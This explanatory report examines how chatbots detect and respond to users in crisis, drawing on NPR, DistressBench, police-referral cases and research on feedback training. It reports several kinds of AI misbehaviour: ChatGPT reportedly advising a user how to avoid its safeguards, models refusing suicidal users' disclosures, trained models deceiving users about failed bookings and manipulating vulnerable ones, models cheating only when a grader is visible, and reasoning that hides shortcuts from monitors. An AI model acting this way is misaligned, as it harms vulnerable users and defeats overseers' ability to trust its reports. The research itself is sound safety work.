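In September 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR tried to find out how users learn that Trusted Contact exists. The reporter, an editor and several other users had never heard about it from ChatGPT. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account, and the app didn't mention the feature during sign-up. When she asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't see such a feature and she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

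This was a small, informal test, and Lim spoke to ChatGPT instead of typing. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice mode, so typed conversations may go better. In those, according to the company, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress, which would be late for many people. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who tried the setup, found it simple but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Users who complete it must then wait for the contact to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

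OpenAI described adoption as good but gave NPR no figures. NPR estimates from the company's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so even a fairly popular feature could miss most of them.

Some evidence suggests that people at risk want a feature like this. Whiteside's organisation runs peer-support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, and in focus groups earlier in 2026 participants asked for a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that human connection is known to protect people, but she wants research on this feature before she believes it is helping to save lives. She added that people who are seriously considering suicide often see themselves as a burden on others, which could make them reluctant to nominate anyone.

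### The police

A report to the police requires neither consent nor advance preparation from the user. According to The Mainstream's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police* (2025), in September 2025 OpenAI didn't report suicidal users to the police, to protect their privacy, but might report an imminent threat to someone else. CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users* described a partial exception for minors, with plans to involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among users under 18.

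OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI concludes there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

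By then, an earlier version of this process had led OpenAI to ban Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without calling the police. Eight months after the ban, on 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

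OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account.

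What happened inside OpenAI is less certain. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Lawsuits described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but that the public relations and policy team overruled them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

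The detector had therefore worked, but the people who read what it found did not pass the case on. If a similar team had read Martin's conversations, they would have needed a rule that counted a chatbot urging a man to avoid his brother as worth reporting, and someone to report it to.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. Under the new rules the company would have reported the June 2025 account. She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so some of the change seems to have come before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force, nobody appears to have applied them to accounts OpenAI had closed under the old ones. She also promised direct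 points of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

OpenAI's reports to the police have apparently become much more common. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal article, puts the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of more than 200 for that quarter alone. If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate has risen more than 25-fold. But OpenAI gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes, so it is impossible to tell how many reports concerned a real danger. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

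Anthropic also occasionally contacts the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two cases within six weeks. In one, a San Francisco user allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that there was no published threshold for contacting the police in either case.

None of this would apply to Martin, who has threatened nobody. Reports to the police could hinder a misaligned model that was trying to get a user to hurt someone, since the planning might show up in the chat, but the model could interfere with the reporting. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) relays a finding by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and avoid being flagged. A chatbot trained to be helpful may answer such a question as it would any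 other, without any plan of its own. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, among other things, whether ChatGPT's responses could influence behaviour. The commissioner's office has ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies and Van Rootselaar's conversations, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

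## How reliably do the safeguards notice a crisis and act on it?

A chatbot can notice danger and fail to act on it, much as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge attack. When Martin writes that he can't see a reason to be here, a model may recognise what he means and answer kindly without telling him who he could ring. Recent tests score noticing a crisis and acting on it separately, and in most of them models are better at noticing.

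### Recognising a crisis and offering help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The invented users include people planning an attempt, people who have just survived one, and people with psychosis or an eating disorder. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of an average of about ten things a good reply should do, and weighted each from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of its items and added 1,731 of their own.

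A model's score is the weighted share of items that its reply satisfies. A reply that satisfies the first two of three items weighted 20, 10 and 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Three AI judges mark each item and the majority decides. On 75 conversations that clinicians also marked, the judges agreed with individual clinicians slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test. Its AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77. The same clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, which may be a bigger weakness of such tests than the use of AI judges.

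The best model in DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4 percent of the weighted items. The median model satisfied 71.4 percent and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2 percent. Answers that the clinicians wrote or edited scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians could see the lists of items, so this shows only that a reply can satisfy the lists, not how well a counsellor would do without seeing them.

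The averages hide large differences between the kinds of item:

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

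Models do well when they only have to avoid doing something, but worse when they have to act, for example by calming the person down or naming the right service. The very low figure for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting prompt added a disclaimer item to every list, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it.

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had satisfied every item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3 percent of these, the model missed at least one item about resources. The top-scoring model missed at least one in 15.9 percent.

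Rein and colleagues' study is the basis for Nix's (2026) TIME story, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, a summary of that story, overstates the problem when it reports that in about 35 percent of the test conversations the models saw the distress but offered no useful resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failed conversations and found that 94.5 percent offered some route to human help, and 77 percent named a crisis line or an emergency service. The usual failure was a generic or incomplete referral. Only 5.5 percent offered nothing at any point, or about 2 percent of all the conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis.

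A study from October 2025 found that general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25 percent of conversations, and that companion apps handled the teenagers' problems worse overall, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. UA.News reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message, told TIME that people have contacted the charity after learning about it from a chatbot. She added that it remains unclear how effective such recommendations are.

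Models do not reliably notice a crisis either. Based on the counts that Rein and colleagues report, models satisfied every recognition item in only about two thirds of their attempts. Some of the misses may reflect unclear marking criteria. Clinicians agreed with each other least on these items, because nobody had specified whether a reply must name the person's distress or may simply show that it has been understood. Llama 4 Maverick's misses are harder to explain this way, since it satisfied only a fifth of the recognition items. Scores rose little with urgency, averaging 70.0 percent for users who were planning to harm themselves and 71.9 percent for users who were already acting.

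### Why models leave things out

A model might omit a crisis line because it fails to detect that one is needed, or because its training favors a different kind of reply. Rein and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations with 22 of the models. They paired each model's failed reply with one that satisfied the missing item and, without labeling either, asked the model which was better to send. In a second round, they showed the model the item and asked which reply satisfied it.

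For 85 percent of the lost marks, the model had not chosen the right reply as the better message but could identify it once given the item. Only 4.1 percent of the lost marks came from the model being unable to tell the two replies apart. When the missing item concerned resources, 39.4 percent of the models' written explanations defended leaving it out. Style explains part of this, since models chose the alternative more often when another AI model had written it (34.0 percent of the time instead of 10.4 percent). Still, a company can probably train away a different standard more easily than it can add a missing ability, and for each kind of item, at least one model on the market already does fairly well.

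Muse Spark 1.2 owes part of its lead to the length of its replies, since longer replies satisfy more items. The model with the longest replies, probably Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group. Someone in crisis may not read a reply that long. A simple correction for length moves the model from first place to seventh.

DistressBench also tests models on their own, with a general instruction to be a helpful assistant and without banners, routers or trusted contacts. On Claude.ai, the banner could supply a helpline that the reply left out, so the 35.3 percent figure probably overstates how often a user of a finished product would go without a referral.

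But extra components introduce errors of their own. One of the tested services returned no text in 7.5 percent of conversations, including 34.2 percent of those in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored all of these empty responses as safe.

### What a flag changes

A detector's flag can improve a reply only if the model that receives it can act on it appropriately. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* by giving eight models about 3,200 posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Each model answered every post with no extra information, with labels for the signs of suicide or self-harm in the post, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped to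 write, and with both the labels and the protocol. The protocol sets out how to acknowledge the person, check their immediate safety and direct them to support, depending on how serious the concern is.

An AI judge then checked each answer for 29 possible faults. When the models had no help, between 17.8 and 63.9 percent of their answers to the Reddit posts had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common fault was overlooking what the person had disclosed. Some models also declined to engage. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in more than a fifth of cases.

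The labels made models engage more often but did not reliably make their answers safer, and sometimes the answers got worse. The protocol consistently reduced both the faults and the refusals.

Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals in the models' internal activity. They recorded a model's activity on ordinary harmful requests, none about suicide, and subtracted the average for harmless requests. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing. When they removed this direction from the activity of the two models that refused most, both refused suicidal users less often. The models had apparently been treating users' disclosures much like dangerous requests. However, their answers did not reliably become safer, so a model that refuses less also has to learn how to respond safely.

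Several of the eight models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and each saw a single post instead of a conversation. The result is still relevant to ChatGPT's router. If the router passes Martin's message to another model, or gives the same model more time to think, that should help to the extent that clinicians' guidance has shaped the model's answers. Without such guidance, flagging the message might change very little, but OpenAI does include it in training.

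### OpenAI's own scores

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble in a given week, together with scores for an update to GPT-5, then the default model. The scores come from automated marking of more than 1,000 conversations on each topic, which the company chose because they were difficult:

| Topic | Weekly users with possible signs | GPT-5 in August 2025 | GPT-5 in October 2025 |
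|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The last row is closest to Martin's situation. In it, OpenAI looks for users who may be attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The rise from 50 to 97 percent in about two months suggests that a developer that decides to change how a model treats such users can do so quickly.

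However, OpenAI wrote the rules, picked the conversations and built the automated marker. Clinicians who had not trained the new model compared it with the older GPT-4o and found a more modest improvement, with 42 percent fewer undesired answers on emotional reliance and 52 percent fewer on suicide and self-harm. These results don't contradict the table, because they use a different starting point. OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65 percent in real use.

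None of these scores applies to the current version of ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its May 2026 figures are for a later default model and come from different tests.

Outside evidence supports the trend toward safer chatbots. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of various models. Current chatbots almost never explicitly encouraged suicide. Earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had reinforced users' delusions in up to 82 percent of simulated chats. But Transluce found that when a user asks for a story or role-play about their own death, models still often treat the request as an ordinary writing task.

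### Slow and indirect signals

Martin's trouble builds up over months, but most tests last a few minutes. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2 percent on conversations with one user message and 68.5 percent on longer ones, nearly all of which had three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not establish whether the models got worse as the conversation went on or the longer conversations were simply harder.

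They also published 20 much longer transcripts, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to provoke failures in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. Fifteen contained flattering or overly agreeable replies, ten showed emotional dependence and ten reinforced psychosis. These were the most common faults, and they are the ones that would keep Martin coming back every night. However, the sample is small, and the testers were trying to make the model fail.

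Anthropic reported a similar drop in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. In conversations with several turns, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent and the older Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. Some of the drop may come from stricter grading, because the multi-turn test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

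Anthropic has since replaced those models. Its June 2026 documentation for the newer Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions "some regressions" in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Updates to Claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with these regressions, but only for people who use Claude.ai.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The admission came as a lawsuit by a California couple, Maria and Matt Raine, was making headlines. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that the Raines say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denies families' claims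 that its chatbot encouraged self-harm.

For a person who is being exploited, safeguards that wear down with use are worse than safeguards that fail at random, because they are least reliable with the people who talk to the model most. If a model misses one message in ten at random, it will probably catch a later one.

OpenAI reported progress two months later, with over 95 percent reliability in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to go wrong. The published chart covers requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm, where failure is easiest to define.

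In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains for cases in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, where the safety summaries apply, they improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent of cases or from 60 to 90 percent.

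A signal can also be indirect from the start. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested whether four models caught explicit statements, such as "I want to die", and masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills or of not knowing how much longer one can go on. It used 17 invented conversations with people caring for a relative, some covering several months. On average, the models caught 36.9 percent of the explicit signals and 13.8 percent of the masked ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 58.3 and 31.2 percent, respectively.

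These absolute figures are hard to believe. The median model in DistressBench satisfied 82.5 percent of the recognition items, which is a large gap even for a newer model. Madad, who works for the caregiving company GiveCare, used a single AI judge and had not yet compared its marks with those of human experts. The difference between explicit and masked signals is probably more reliable than either figure, because the same judge marked both. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may show a smaller difference.

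Common Sense Media (2025) tested chatbots as teenagers might use them and found the same pattern that November. Models gave appropriate, though rather scripted, answers to clear prompts about mental health, but in longer conversations they missed scattered clues and became distracted. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens nine months later, so the finding describes an earlier product.

### The arithmetic of rare events

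DistressBench contains only conversations about suicide and self-harm. A detector on a real service has to find such conversations among far more about recipes, homework and CVs, so false alarms are a much bigger problem than you would expect from the test scores.

A detector's recall is the share of real cases it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among everything the detector checks.

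OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 people in every million. A detector with 95 percent recall would flag 1,425 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, it would add 9,985 false flags. Its precision would then be about 12.5 percent, meaning that about seven in eight of the 11,410 people flagged did not show these signs.

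Reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent helps a great deal, but only because the condition is still fairly common. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for something that affects 10 users in a million:

| Real cases per million users | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 1,500 | 0.1% | 1,425 | about 1,000 | 59% |
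| 10 | 1% | 9 or 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 or 10 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

The recall and the false-alarm rates are assumptions. OpenAI gives neither for its detectors, but it acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

False alarms become a practical problem at OpenAI's scale. Bentley and colleagues put OpenAI's 0.15 percent at roughly 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million users. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, a detector would wrongly flag almost 800,000 people every week. Showing them all a crisis line does little harm, but a small team of reviewers could not read that many conversations, let alone review each in under an hour, OpenAI's target for Trusted Contact. OpenAI presumably requires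 much stronger evidence before sending a case to a reviewer, and a stricter threshold means missing more of the people who are really in danger.

A detector that scores every message has an even harder task. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 messages a week has almost a 5 percent chance of a false flag that week. To wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of such users each week, it would have to limit its errors to about one in 50,000 harmless messages.

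Companies can improve precision by checking twice. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this approach for hacking, with a first check that screens all traffic and a second, separate model that examines whatever the first one flags. If a similar second check for suicide risk kept 90 percent of the true flags and dismissed 95 percent of the false ones, about 1,280 true flags and 500 false ones would remain from the first row of the table, and precision would rise from 12.5 to about 72 percent. This estimate is optimistic because the second check is likely to misclassify some of the same conversations as the first.

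The same two checks help much less when the event is very rare. Nobody knows how many users a chatbot has drawn into working for it, but suppose it is 10 in a million, and a company has a detector for these cases as good as the one above. After the second check, about 9 true flags and 500 false ones would remain, so reviewers would have to read around 60 conversations to find one Martin. A company looking for such cases could do that, and it would be far better than reading conversations at random, but the flags would be a poor basis for alerting 60 families. For half of the flags to be correct after a single check, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one user in 100,000.

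## Do models learn to single out vulnerable users?

A detector has to find a few endangered users among millions, and false alarms limit how well it can do so. A chat model might learn to find them as a by-product of its training, if the users who are easiest to influence also reward it for bad advice. The main evidence is an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, to please users played by other AI models.

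### Training on thumbs-up

Companies usually pay people to rate a model's answers. Ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up, are free and plentiful, so there is a commercial reason to train on them too. Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a user might give a thumbs-up to an answer that is bad for them:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
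|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants to give in to it | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To pretend that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, because the simulated user then has a good time | To leave out the drawbacks |
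| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Training ran in rounds:

1. The model talks to a batch of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never meets the same one twice.
2. A second AI model takes the user's point of view and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
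3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are not used.
4. A training method called KTO, which needs only good and bad examples, makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely.
5. The updated model talks to the next batch.

The model's answers varied slightly by chance, and each round of training reinforced the variations that users liked. Although nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to do it without anyone noticing.

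### The 2 percent

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement to keep drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into vulnerable users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others, who did not. Each user came with a background note, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep, that hinted at the user's group. One note described a vulnerable user as "extremely trusting of the chatbot therapist's advice, even when it seems questionable."

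Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly.

An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 7. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
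| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.96 |
| Gives everyone harmful encouragement | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 7.04 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.08 points, which a company tracking overall satisfaction would hardly notice. But the training method uses the best-rated conversations, which are likely to include those rated 9.

The model also has to identify which users are vulnerable. With these ratings, harmful encouragement raises the expected rating only if the probability that a user is vulnerable is above about 56 percent. When one user in 50 is vulnerable, reaching that threshold requires a cue about 60 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A detector faces the same base-rate problem. In the experiment, the model avoided it because the background note practically labelled the vulnerable users.

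Williams and colleagues saw this weakness and tried less obvious cues:

- They removed the note and left only the user's message. If the message made the difference fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. If the difference was hard to see, the model struggled after one message but had no trouble after two.
- They gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20 percent of the others.
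- They made favourite colour the only difference. The model learned that users who liked red would reward bad advice and users who liked blue would not. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful.

However, half of the users in these follow-up runs were vulnerable, so with the invented ratings, a cue only 1.25 times as common among vulnerable users would be enough. The model could therefore find a rare group with an obvious cue or a common group with a faint one, but nobody tested it on a rare group with a faint cue.

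Martin has given the chatbot a clear sign that he is vulnerable by telling it about his troubles. But people like him may be rarer than one in 50, because Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in only about one conversation in 300. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting would weaken if vulnerable users made up an even smaller share.

### Two remedies

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public collections of safe and harmful answers to the training data, to keep teaching the model to be safe while it learned from users. This had little effect on the harmful advice in therapy-talk, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

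They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions: one used a general instruction, one used a written set of principles, one scored harm from 1 to 5, and one kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

The judge filtered conversations well in therapy-talk and political-questions, where bad answers are easy to recognise. The conversations it let through were much less harmful than the model's average output, but the model could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained.

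In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which also hid the failure from them. The judge let much of this steering through, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions said that the user did not and that hiding an error counted as deception. Users eventually discover a false confirmation, but someone who has decided not to travel may never find out that the tool failed.

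The advice that isolates Martin resembles the steering more than the false confirmation. A judge would probably reject an instruction to cut off his brother for good, but could accept a suggestion to put off their next call until Martin feels stronger, which might keep the two apart just as well.

### Why ordinary tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests of toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad answers. The therapy-talk model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users showed no difference from the original model.

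The tests contain nothing that would set off the behaviour, such as a lonely person asking for permission to start drinking again. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Another asks for feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution that the user claims to like or dislike. The toxicity test gives the model the beginning of a sentence to complete.

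Asking the model directly didn't help either. A model that had learned to recommend drugs to dependent users said, when asked, that recommending them was never excusable. The safety examples made matters worse in one respect. They improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so a company relying on the scores would have concluded that the examples had worked.

An AI judge could spot the more blatant behaviour by reading the model's answers to the kinds of users the model was trained on. Only the company that trained the model can easily run this check, which is one argument for monitoring how a chatbot behaves in real conversations.

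### Whether the model meant to do it

The experiment falls between planned and unplanned exploitation. Unlike a model that flatters everyone, this one picked out particular people, but it learned to do so from ratings and may have had no aim of its own.

Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users of whom 10 percent were vulnerable to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. With a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy," and then told him to take a small hit. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he seemed open to other ways of coping, the model planned to warn him about relapsing.

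That sentence is weak evidence of a motive, even though it looks like one. The instructions pushed the model to keep looking for a reason behind each of its goals, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to motivated reasoning in people, who find justifications for what they are already inclined to do.

The model also never asked anyone for anything beyond a good rating. It learned to notice vulnerability and tell people a convenient story, which are two of the six steps that turn Martin into a helper. Rewarding it for a thumbs-up gave it no reason to learn how to ask for a web-hosting account.

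### How far the result carries

The users were all simulated by AI models that had been told what to like, and parts of the set-up were artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about a bond between user and chatbot that grows over weeks.

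Llama-3-8B-Instruct was small in 2024 and is far behind the models people use in late 2026. The harmful behaviour was not unique to Llama, since it also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times as big. A much stronger model might be better at recognising which users are vulnerable, but it would also have had more thorough safety training, and it is hard to say which would matter more.

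The source of the ratings probably matters as well. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, their messages give the model information about the rater. This may help explain why, in the study by Sharma and colleagues, users' own ratings favoured distorting conversations more clearly than a preference model's scores did.

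Williams and colleagues point to a possible link with real cases, since the best-known early reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. This is only a correlation across a handful of cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon provided a larger example with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

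OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, the company combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

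This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update is still good evidence that user ratings can make a major product agree with users in harmful ways, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

The checks before release failed much as they had in the experiment. Automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also looked good, partly because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval in ways that harm them will score well on those ratings. A few expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

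OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to hold back its release. It did not promise to stop training on user ratings, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The company noticed the problem within days because the flattery was so widespread. If the update had changed ChatGPT's behaviour towards only one user in 50, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

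### Evidence from newer models

Researchers are still studying targeting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users of AI assistants. Other recent work supports parts of the mechanism.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can teach a model false information, which it then repeats to others. Those users meant to corrupt the model, whereas the vulnerable users in therapy-talk merely liked what they heard. But both results suggest that a small minority of users can strongly influence a model trained on feedback.

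A closer parallel is an August 2026 experiment on a much stronger model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. On matters unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

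In both Hacker Opus and the therapy-talk model, flawed rewards produced bad behaviour that depended on a cue, so a test without the cue would have missed it. Hacker Opus responded to signs of a grader and the therapy-talk model to signs of a vulnerable person, so neither result replicates the other.

### When the signs disappear first

In its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, where a model earns a high score without properly doing the task.

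Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less, but features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

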